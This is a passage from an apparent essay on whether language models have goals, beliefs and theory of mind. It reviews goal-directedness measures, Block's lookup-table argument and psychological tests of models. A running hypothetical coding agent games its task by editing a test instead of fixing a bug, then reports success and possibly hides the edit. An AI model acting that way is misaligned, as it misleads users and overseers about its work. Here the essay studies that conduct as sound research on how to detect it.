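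Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made a general test out of such comparisons. They describe a device by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. For each category they take a large set of hypotheses and average the probabilities that these give to the observed behaviour. If M_g is the average for agents, M_d is the average for devices and the two categories start out equally likely, then:

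P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The device hypotheses were that each move depended only on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. By this test, a triangle that circled for 25 steps was almost certainly a device, and so was one that followed the walls. One that went straight to the magenta balloon was classed as an agent, with odds of roughly 940 to 1. Even a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away counted as an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

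Another result shows how much the calculation depends on the list of hypotheses. It gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device. Neither kind of hypothesis described the triangle well, but there was no third category, so the calculation favored the kind that fit slightly better.

In the other case, the triangle set off towards one balloon, then turned back and went to a different one. If agents had to keep a single goal throughout, the device hypotheses explained this path far better than the agent hypotheses did. When the researchers added agents that occasionally change their goal, the agent hypotheses explained the same path better, by just as overwhelming a margin.

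Considering every possible hypothesis doesn't solve this problem. Orseau and colleagues discuss a version in which the devices are all possible computer programs, and each program starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. Some of these programs consist of a general-purpose planner followed by a goal. Such a program counts as a device, but it does exactly what an agent with that goal would do, and its description is longer than the goal's only by the length of the planner. So however long the observer watches, the odds in favour of "agent" can't rise above a fixed limit. If the weights also penalise programs that take a long time to run, everything may look like an agent instead. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving agents a lower starting weight, but then the verdict depends partly on how much lower they set it.

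The test does handle one common objection to describing language models as agents, that a trained network merely turns inputs into outputs. Orseau and colleagues consider the part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that picks moves without searching ahead. This part only reacts to the position on the board, but a description of how it does so is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. They treat the thermostat, McCarthy's example, as a borderline case because its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple.

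### Measuring how goal-directed something is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of a choice between two categories. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. They ask how much better we can predict the mouse's movement if we assume it is trying to get the cheese.

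Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation:

MEG(π) = max over *q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, given as the probability of each choice in each situation, and E is the average over that behaviour. The sum runs over the system's decisions, *d* is the choice it makes, *s* is what it observes beforehand and *n* is the number of options. Each *q* is the predicted behaviour of a system that pursues the goal with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. We take the score of the *q* that best predicts the actual choices and subtract the score of a purely random guess.

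The best prediction gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of going towards the cheese. The prediction's average score, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess scores log ½, or about −0.69. The difference, about 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of about 0.69, the highest possible value for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same MEG, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system does so well or so badly by accident.

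MEG resembles the robot calculation, but it compares the goal-based explanation only with random movement, so the circumstances have to rule out stored routes. In this example, a mouse that always turns left scores zero, because the cheese keeps changing sides and knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict the mouse's movement. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69.

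The score also depends on which goals the observer considers. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid and measured a system that always took the best route. Its score for the goal of reaching the target fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. When they instead searched for the goal that best predicted the system's behavior, the score stayed high, because they found the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares of the target.

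This freedom to choose goals is a problem for language models. We can always say that a model's goal was to print exactly what it printed, and a system that always gives the same output to the same input then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. For the coding agent, we would have to choose something its text affects, such as whether the tests pass or whether the program works, and a high score for one doesn't imply a high score for the other.

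A system can also miss a target through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly off. The researchers estimated R* by testing how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only job. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of this ability would produce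 18 cm. GD is then two thirds.

Most of the models tested fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. These models were available in early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores also depend on the assumption that the assigned goal is the right one to test. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal half-heartedly, or fully pursuing a slightly different one, such as producing an acceptable tower in a few steps.

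### Looking inside for the goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a test similar to moving the charger and also examined the network. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable language model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square in small mazes presented as text. They found no statistically significant change in its performance when they swapped the start and the goal, or rotated or reflected the maze. This is good evidence that the model was not just following a stored route or favouring one direction.

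The model sometimes moved towards keys as well as the goal square. In some mazes the researchers included a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and when it made a wrong move, the move was towards the key 75% of the time. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could call this a second, weaker goal or a habit, and the results fit both descriptions.

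They also trained a separate small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. It often missed the exact positions of the model and the goal, but its guesses were less than two squares off on average. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% would have been right if the reconstructed maps had been accurate. We explain a person who walks confidently in the wrong direction in the same way, by saying that she wants to get to the station but is mistaken about where it is.

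The evidence for this attractive explanation is incomplete. Some bad moves would look right on almost any slightly inaccurate map, so the 58% probably includes some coincidences. More importantly, the fact that another network can extract a map from the model's activity doesn't show that the model uses this map to choose its moves. The researchers could change the model's choices by altering the activity directly, but only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They regard the causal connection as an open question.

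### What the verdicts are relative to

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only measures how well a system fits the model the observer chose for it.

One of their arguments concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might not run if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. The coding agent's goal might be to pass this test, to pass tests in general, to satisfy the user or to finish the task. Every added detail produces another candidate goal, and one episode is compatible with a great many of them.

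Another argument is that when systems respond to each other, the calculations needed to explain their behavior quickly become too large to carry out. Suppose two mice are competing for cheese and one walks away. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To find out which, we have to consider what it expects the other mouse to do, which depends on what the other mouse expects of it.

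Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a network, because two networks can do the same thing with very different weights, and Arghal and colleagues reconstructed their maps from a network's activity while it was working, not from its weights.

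They are right that every verdict is relative to the alternatives considered, but that doesn't make the verdict a matter of taste. Given the robot's ten steps and the two hypotheses, everyone gets the same ratio of 366,000. Someone who objects to the comparison can propose a third hypothesis, and both sides can then look for an experiment that distinguishes it from the other two. Moving the charger rules out the stored route but not, for example, a simple rule that makes the robot steer towards a light on the charger. To test that rule, we can cover the light or put a similar one somewhere else.

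A report that an agent is goal-directed should therefore specify the goal and the rival explanations. For the coding agent, hidden tests could help distinguish the goal of passing tests from the goal of producing a working program. Even a clear result wouldn't show that the agent wants anything in Searle's sense, because none of these calculations includes the rival hypothesis that it only behaves as if it had the goal. That hypothesis predicts exactly the same behaviour, so no behavioural evidence can count against it.

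### From "it answers questions" to belief

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly, without using probabilities. They start from ordinary observations, such as that a chatbot answers questions, and argue that it knows things and therefore has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues describe the book as a broad defence of inflationism that takes no position on consciousness.

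If the word "answers" already implies understanding, a sceptic about machine minds can reject the argument's first premise. If it is a neutral report of what the chatbot does, she has to accept that premise and find a fault in a later step.

The word "answer" has a loose sense and a fuller one. In the loose sense, an answer is an output that a person can use to settle a question. A talking clock answers "What time is it?" when someone presses the button, and no one concludes that the clock knows the time. Chatbots clearly answer questions in this sense, but it doesn't follow that they know anything. In the fuller sense, to answer is to understand what someone is asking and tell them something in reply. Answering in this sense comes much closer to implying knowledge or belief, but the dispute is about whether chatbots do this. Grzankowski and colleagues write carefully that language models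 "can (or at least appear to)" ask and answer questions.

Even in the fuller sense, answering doesn't guarantee knowledge. A quiz contestant may just be guessing when she answers "Canberra". We credit her with knowledge if she reliably gets such questions right, however the quizmaster words them.

Cappelen and Dever could reply that we don't demand a neutral vocabulary when we talk about people. We say that a colleague answered when we asked where the meeting was, not that she emitted sounds we could use to locate it, and we need a special reason to withdraw the word "answered". That is true of people, but we already have plenty of other evidence that our colleagues have minds. With a new kind of system, we need to find out whether the usual word applies.

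The evidence can be reported without the disputed word. Suppose a chatbot receives a hundred differently worded requests that depend on the capital of Australia. Some are direct questions, some ask for a travel plan, and some mistakenly assume that the capital is Sydney. In 96 cases the output fits Canberra. A sceptic can accept all of this. "It believes that Canberra is the capital" is also a short description that covers most of the results and predicts new ones, so by Dennett's standard it picks out a real pattern. This is a better argument for belief than the one from "answers", because it depends on the consistency of the chatbot's outputs and not on a word chosen to describe them.

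The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief" for those who want to go this far without claiming that the chatbot literally believes anything. On his definition, a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted, by a suitable method, as that of something that believes *p*. He uses the term in asking what people are talking to when they talk to a language model.

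The claim that a chatbot quasi-believes something is literal, unlike an as-if attribution such as the technician's remark about her laptop. It is false if the interpretation doesn't fit the chatbot's behaviour. It doesn't require any particular state inside the system, whereas a functional description does.

The notion of quasi-belief is deliberately undemanding. A thermostat may quasi-believe that the room is cold, depending on what counts as a suitable method of interpretation. The notion also doesn't settle which of several rival interpretations is right. Whether the coding agent quasi-believes that the bug is fixed still depends on evidence such as whether it hides the edit when asked about it.

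If the agent does hide the edit, its closing message may be a quasi-lie. On Dennett's view, lying may involve little more than this, provided the interpretation keeps predicting the agent's behavior in new situations. Searle would still say the agent was only acting as if it had lied.

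## What psychological tests on AI systems can show

If the coding agent hides its edit when someone asks about it, this is some evidence that its closing message was a quasi-lie. Asking the agent about its edit is a simple psychological test. Psychologists give people tasks and infer their abilities from the answers, and researchers now give many of the same tasks to language models. The inference can be wrong, because a system might give the right answers without having the ability the task is meant to measure.

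### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an extreme case, a machine that takes all its replies from a stored list of conversations. A large team of programmers writes the list, which contains every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one of them always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

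This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, intelligence can't be just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, since the machine can do that. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. The view excludes only certain kinds of processing, and Block accepts that Martians with mental processes very different from ours could be intelligent.

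To explain what is wrong with the lookup machine, he compares it to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his play is no evidence of his own ability because the moves are theirs. Similarly, if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first.

Block's argument doesn't apply to every machine, even though people design them all. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he would credit the resulting intelligence to the machine, just as we credit a child's intelligence to the child and not to the parents. His argument therefore doesn't rule out intelligence in trained networks, and we have to find out whether they look up their answers or work them out.

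McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that people needn't have written the table. Suppose someone used automatic rewriting rules to turn a program that modelled a human mind into an enormous table that gave the same answers. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them. Block could reply that any thinking took place while the table's entries were being computed, so the table now repeats the program's answers as Jones repeats the grandmasters' moves.

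### Whether a language model could be such a table

Suppose that a conversation is only 100 words long and that each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 possibilities for each of the 100 places, so the number of possible strings is:

(10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation was even larger, at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He assumed 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each.

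Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ strings are gibberish, but the programmers can leave out only some of them, because the judge may type gibberish and the machine must have a reply ready. They can save much more space by storing only one reply to each remark. The table then has to cover only what the judge might type, which is still 10²⁰⁰ sequences if the judge types half of the words.

A language model can store far less than this. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. A network with a trillion parameters could therefore store about 3.6 × 10¹² bits. Recording 100 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 1,330 bits, so the network could store about 2.7 billion such strings.

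The calculation assumes that the rate holds for much larger networks than those Morris and colleagues trained, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on earlier research. But even if the estimate were a billion times too low, the network could not store 10²⁰⁰ replies.

No other physical device could pass a Turing test by memorizing responses either. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) uses the physical limits on storing and sending information to calculate how long a test such a machine could pass. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), by the same author, summarizes the result as no more than a few seconds.

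Block had already replied to objections of this kind. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if even one exception is logically possible, so the physical argument doesn't save it. The argument does matter for testing an actual machine, because it rules out one explanation of why the machine did well.

It doesn't follow that the machine thinks. Block suggested that a machine might do as well as most people by combining a small table with a bag of tricks. His model for the tricks was a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so a sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program was about 200 lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

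*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the suspicion that language models store many answers and adapt them to new questions with shallow rules of thumb. We can test this by asking questions whose answers the model can't have stored. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include the answer to 13 × 12. A system that reliably gets such questions right must be using some general method, although that method may still be shallow.

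Training can also replace memorised answers with a general method. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised answers, then learned a general procedure for calculating them, and finally lost the parts that had stored the memorised answers. Morris and colleagues found a similar change in their models, which memorised their training data until their capacity was full and only then began to generalise. Whether a language model memorises answers or works them out therefore probably depends on the task and the training, and researchers have to test one ability at a time.

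### False beliefs and altered stories

Researchers have argued most about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The standard test for children is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The tester then asks where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", a child has to keep track of what Sally believes as well as where the marble is.

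In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models tests of this kind. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites his work among several studies in which models often did as well as people or better. Also in 2023, Tomer Ullman reported that models failed when he made trivial changes to the tasks.

For example, suppose that Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble. A reader who tracks Sally's beliefs expects her to look in the box. A system that has only learned how such stories usually end will still answer "in the basket". Although the models of 2023 are out of date, testers still have reason to alter the stories. Newer models have had even more chance to learn the standard versions, because so much has been published about them.

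### Playing against an opponent

To test theory of mind without stories, Sohail and colleagues had people and language models play games in which success depends on anticipating an opponent. In one, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when she doesn't.

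In this experiment, 67 people and several language models played the employee for 150 rounds each. The employer was a computer program that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for what its own past choices would lead the employee to expect. Three of the models played both under plain instructions to make a choice and under instructions to predict the employer's choice first. GPT-5, which reasons at length without being told to, received only the plain instructions.

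The researchers then compared the players' choices with several possible strategies. A player using trial and error repeats choices that were rewarded before. A tracking player estimates how often the employer inspects, then bases her choices on that estimate. An influencing player also considers how her own choices will change what the employer expects of her.

| Player | Average payoff, from 0 to 1 | Strategy that best fitted the choices |
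|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | Influencing |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | Influencing |
| GPT-4.1, plain instructions | 0.37 | Trial and error |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.56 | Influencing |
| DeepSeek, plain instructions | 0.36 | Trial and error |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.50 | Tracking |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plain instructions | 0.28 | None that involves learning |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 0.45 | Influencing |

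GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. Under plain instructions, GPT-4.1 worked in only 5% of rounds and scored badly. Changing the prompt, with no change to its weights, brought it up to the human level. Someone who had seen only the low score might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4.1 couldn't anticipate an opponent.

The last column needs more caution. The influencing strategy fitted Gemini's choices best when it predicted first, but its predictions of the employer were significantly worse than chance, so the fit describes a pattern in its choices and doesn't show that it understood its opponent. The best strategy is also only the best of those on the list, and it can still fit poorly. Trial and error fitted DeepSeek's choices best under plain instructions, but when the researchers simulated a player using the fitted strategy, it worked in 66% of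 rounds, compared with about 1% for DeepSeek.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents that reasoned to different depths. For example, if you often play rock, an opponent who notices will play paper, and you can win by thinking one step further and playing scissors. Each opponent played 40 rounds. In the models' version, the researchers replaced the names of the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models are biased towards some of the usual words.

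People did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated, and DeepSeek did much worse. GPT-5 did better and scored higher than people against every opponent. The researchers collected these data between August and October 2025, so the weaker results in particular are limited evidence about the best current models.

GPT-5's advantage over people is hard to interpret because they played under different conditions. Before every choice, the models received a list of the last ten rounds, and they had no time limit. People had to remember what had happened and choose within three seconds. GPT-5 may have anticipated its opponents better, or it may have benefited from having the list. Sohail and colleagues also estimated how often each player correctly adapted to the opponent's depth of reasoning. Players who adapted more often tended to score slightly higher, but the relation was not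 statistically significant in any group, including humans.

### Whether the test still measures the same thing

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the capacity it is named after. Nobody can observe theory of mind directly, so psychologists check whether test scores relate to other things as they would expect if the test measured it.

The inspection game passed such a check for people. Sohail and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to influencing the employer. As predicted, people who gave this more weight switched between working and shirking more often and earned more. Among the language models, these relations were weaker, and only some held.

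This is probably because the models' runs hardly differed from one another. The study's 2,099 language-model participants were repeated runs of four models, and for three of the models the researchers set the software to favour the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Testing one person fifty times can't show which traits go together in a population. Sohail and colleagues concluded that they could interpret these relations only for people. The evidence that justified the test's name came from people, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it for the models, though this doesn't show that the models lacked the ability.

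A test result can also mean something different for a model than for a person because they have different shortcuts available. A vocabulary test, for example, measures vocabulary only if test-takers can't use a dictionary. Psychologists didn't have to design false-belief tests to rule out familiarity with hundreds of similar tests, because people rarely have it, but a language model may well have read that many.

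In *From Minds to Models*, Guidetti and Ryan (2026) adapted the Implicit Association Test to study bias in language models. The test measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Speed means little for a language model, so they asked three older GPT models to write about such things as "a brave leader" or a wedding tradition. Each question had one version for each of eight racial categories and one that mentioned no race. Software scored the tone of all 378 answers from −1 to 1. Answers about Europeans averaged 0.60 and answers about Indigenous Australians averaged 0.28.

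The statistical evidence was weak. The overall effect of racial category was barely significant, and it disappeared when the researchers analysed the ranks of the scores instead of the scores themselves. The main problem would have remained even with a hundred times as many answers. As Guidetti and Ryan point out, a low score can come from either a biased evaluation or a grim subject. An answer about an Indigenous Australian leader may mention the dispossession and violence that the leader fought against, and the software would give it a low score even if the model described the leader with admiration.

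Psychologists faced similar difficulties in the 1970s, when they tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have combined two signs to name something new, or she may have noticed water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a project with another chimpanzee, Nim, at first thought Nim was producing sentences. When he studied video recordings, he found that many of Nim's signs followed his teachers' prompts or repeated what the teachers had just signed.

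When a language model seems to deceive somebody in a transcript, we need to know, as with the story about the swan, how many other runs contained nothing similar and whether something in the prompt suggested the deception. AI researchers have a great advantage over Terrace because they can run the same conversation again with a single sentence removed. But imitation is a harder problem for them. Nim could copy only what his teachers did in front of him, whereas a language model's training text contains many descriptions of people deceiving each other.

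### The argument from fragile performance

Many sceptics use failures like those in Ullman's altered stories to argue that language models don't have the abilities they seem to have. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a tutor whose student does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor begins to suspect that the student has memorised her questions. They set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

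1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails a task of this kind.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

One reply relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what she does on a given occasion. A tired person may make mistakes in her own language without having forgotten its grammar. A language model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" receives the word in pieces, so its mistake may be more like failing to read small print than being unable to count. GPT-4.1's low score under plain instructions is another example of performance falling short of competence.

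This reply could excuse any failure, so anyone who uses it should propose a way to test it. If the model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it reads the word in pieces, it should do better when someone types spaces between the letters. If it still miscounts, the excuse is much weaker.

Another reply is that people also fail in strange but predictable ways. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often confidently remember seeing "sleep" on it, though it wasn't there. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, without noticing that it was Noah's ark. Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father has just died and a surgeon can't operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models have given this answer even when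 the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason, because we have plenty of other evidence that they can. For language models, that other evidence is in dispute. The comparison shows that a failure of this kind isn't decisive, but it doesn't make the model's successes any more convincing.

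The argument also depends on how strictly we define the ability, which the tests can't settle. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of belief, a system without it has no beliefs, however well it answers questions. If it only tends to accompany belief in humans, its absence doesn't show that a system lacks beliefs. Choosing tasks requires a similar judgment. A false-belief story with new names is hardly a new task, but nobody has a rule for how different a story must be before success on it counts as more than repetition.

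### The argument from causal history

Other sceptics start from how a language model came to produce its output. One version of their argument is that mental states are unnecessary to explain it:

1. The model's training on human text, or the arithmetic inside the network, fully explains the output.
2. This explanation competes with one that mentions a mental state, and it is better because it assumes less.
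3. The output is therefore no evidence that the model has the mental state.

Grzankowski and colleagues reject the second step for most mental states. The activity of nerve cells explains why a woman reaches for her umbrella, and so does her belief that it is raining. We don't usually think these explanations compete, so anyone who thinks they do in a machine would need to explain the difference. Training to predict text doesn't rule out reasoning. A network might predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning or by remembering a famous sentence.

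An explanation that assumes less is also preferable only if the competing explanations are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" is true of every output, right or wrong, so it doesn't help us predict which problems the model will solve. "It has a theory of mind" lets us predict, for example, that the model will answer correctly when Sally is at the window.

This is a good reply, but it limits what else a defender of machine minds can say. The claim that a model has a theory of mind is informative only because the model might fail the altered story. If the defender excuses each failure as a problem of performance rather than competence, her explanation no longer predicts much more about the model's behavior than "it predicts the next token" does.

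Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can succeed for consciousness. Training on text full of people's descriptions of their experiences may fully explain why a model produces similar ones, whether or not it has experiences.

Another version of the argument tries to show that a mental explanation isn't even possible:

1. A system can understand language only if it has the right kind of history, for example one in which it shared thoughts with a listener.
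2. A language model has no such history.
3. Its fluent text therefore can't be evidence that it understands anything.

Emily Bender and colleagues argued along these lines in 2021. Grzankowski and colleagues question both premises. When developers train a network on people's ratings of its answers, the network may learn to represent what readers know and want. This is only a possibility, but the sceptic needs to show that it doesn't happen. Philosophers also disagree about which histories understanding requires. The histories that Dretske and Millikan required involve learning or selection, and training a network may be similar enough to count.

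### Modest inflationism and how to resist it

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither argument defeats every claim that language models have mental states. They defend a view they call modest inflationism. It holds that because people constantly describe language models as knowing, believing and wanting things, we have some reason to accept such descriptions, though further evidence could overturn it. They consider this reason stronger for undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, than for consciousness.

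They compare "belief" to "plant". Biologists have corrected ordinary usage in places, for example by deciding that kelp is not a plant, but they still looked for a natural group that included most of what people already called plants. Similarly, anyone who proposes a theory of belief that departs widely from how people use the word needs to explain why so many people are wrong.

Such an explanation is easy to find for language models. People also confided in Weizenbaum's program, and nobody thinks it had a mind. If we tend to see a mind wherever we find fluent replies, then seeing one in language models is weak evidence about the models themselves. Grzankowski and colleagues mention Weizenbaum's program as a case where further evidence overturns the ordinary description. A sceptic can answer that the case shows such descriptions were weak evidence to begin with, at least for anything that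 converses.

Someone can also dispute the undemanding account of belief, which Grzankowski and colleagues take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On this account, to believe that it is raining is to have an internal state that means it is raining and has the causes and effects we normally expect of a belief. They call such a state an F-belief. They admit that human belief may involve more, so the account may be false or incomplete as a theory of people. But they think F-belief is a real and simple kind of mental state that a language model could share with us.

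If a language model has F-beliefs, it trivially believes things in Fodor's sense. The interesting claim, which needs a separate argument, is that such a state is "genuinely mental" even in a system that has nothing else we associate with a mind. The argument given is that Fodor's conditions aren't arbitrary, because they pick out a core function that human beliefs also have. A sceptic can agree that the function is real and shared, but still say that it becomes mental only as part of something richer, just as pumping fluid is a real function that hearts share with garden pumps. None of the tests above could settle this disagreement.

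It is easier to investigate whether a model has F-beliefs at all, but conversation alone can't establish this. Block's machine would produce consistent statements that it was raining in Aunt Bertha's garden without having any state that functioned as a belief. Researchers have to examine a network's internal states to find out whether it differs from Block's machine.

### Looking for the belief inside the network

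For the coding agent, the relevant belief is that the bug is still there. An experimenter could first collect many runs, some in which the agent repaired the program and some in which it only changed the test. She could then train a small separate program to identify which kind of run it was from the network's activity while the agent writes its closing message.

If this works, the activity contains information about something connected with the bug, but not necessarily about the bug itself. The small program might only have detected that the record mentions a test file. To rule this out, she needs runs in which the agent edited a faulty test and the program being tested was correct all along, and runs in which the agent left the tests alone but they missed the bug. If the pattern still follows whether the program being tested works, as far as the agent had evidence about that, it is reasonable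 to say the pattern represents the bug. If it follows the test results instead, the agent may have no separate representation of whether the program works.

Fodor's account also requires the state to have the effects of a belief, and the evidence from Arghal and colleagues' mazes was incomplete on this point. To test for these effects, an experimenter could strengthen or weaken the pattern while the agent is running, as Anthropic's researchers did with emotion vectors. A person who came to believe that the bug remained would go back to the code, put off the next task and write a different report. If changing the pattern changes the agent's commands as well as its message, in ways that suit its instructions, the pattern has many of the effects of a belief. If it changes only whether the message contains the word "fixed", the pattern is closer to a setting that controls wording.

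Some research of this kind already exists for theory of mind. Sohail and colleagues mention a study of several openly available models in which part of the internal activity corresponded to the ability to represent another person's perspective, with a greater share in larger models. They also mention evidence that social reasoning depends on a very small, localised set of parameters. In their own experiments they analysed only the models' responses, so the strategies in the table above are inferred from choices alone.

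Even clear evidence that the agent believed the bug remained wouldn't be enough to show that its closing message was a lie, because a lie must also be intended to mislead someone. The experimenter could test for this intent by telling the agent, in some runs, that the user already knows about the bug and will check the code herself. If the agent still writes that the bug is fixed, the message probably wasn't meant to mislead her.

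## What the words mean when applied to machines

Suppose an experimenter runs all these tests on the coding agent and writes that "the model believes the test passed". Two colleagues could accept all her findings and still disagree about whether this sentence is true, because they understand "believes" differently.

### Four readings of one sentence

On a literal reading, the experimenter is saying that the model has a belief in the ordinary sense, the kind of state a programmer is in after seeing a test pass. The sentence is true if the model is in such a state and false otherwise.

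She may instead be speaking metaphorically, as we do when we say that an old car hates cold mornings. That makes a true point if the car often fails to start in the cold, even though cars have no feelings. Likewise, "The model believes the test passed" makes a true point if the model stops editing and goes on to the next task, as a person with that belief would.

"Believes" could also be a technical term with the same spelling as the everyday word. A research group might stipulate that a model "believes" a statement whenever a small program, trained on the network's internal activity, gives the statement a score above 0.9. Saying that the model "believes" the statement would then describe only that score, and would not imply anything about what the model will do next.

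The experimenter and her colleagues might instead be pretending. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories, although no such man lived there. Likewise, the sentence about the model is true in the pretence if the transcript, read as a story about an assistant, portrays the assistant as thinking that the test passed. The people talking about the model are the ones pretending here, which differs from the role-play view, where the model produces a character's words. Searle's as-if attributions could be either metaphors or pretences of this kind.

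We can find out which reading a speaker intends by asking what would make her take the sentence back. Someone using a metaphor wouldn't take it back even if networks were proven to have no beliefs. Someone using the technical term would take it back if the score turned out to be 0.6. Someone speaking literally might take it back if the model kept trying to make the test pass.

### The case for a literal reading

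Biologists and neuroscientists already apply mental verbs to more than people. Peer-reviewed papers describe fruit flies making decisions, neurons having preferences and bacteria conversing. In *1. The Problem*, a summary of her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor holds that these uses are literal and that the verbs refer to the same capacities as they do in people. She calls this view Literalism. It concerns what such sentences mean, so a Literalist can still think a particular one is false.

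Her main evidence is that scientists have successfully extended mathematical models from people to other things. In the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, evidence about two options builds up until it reaches a limit. If *x* is the running total, each moment changes it as follows:

*x* → *x* + *v* + noise

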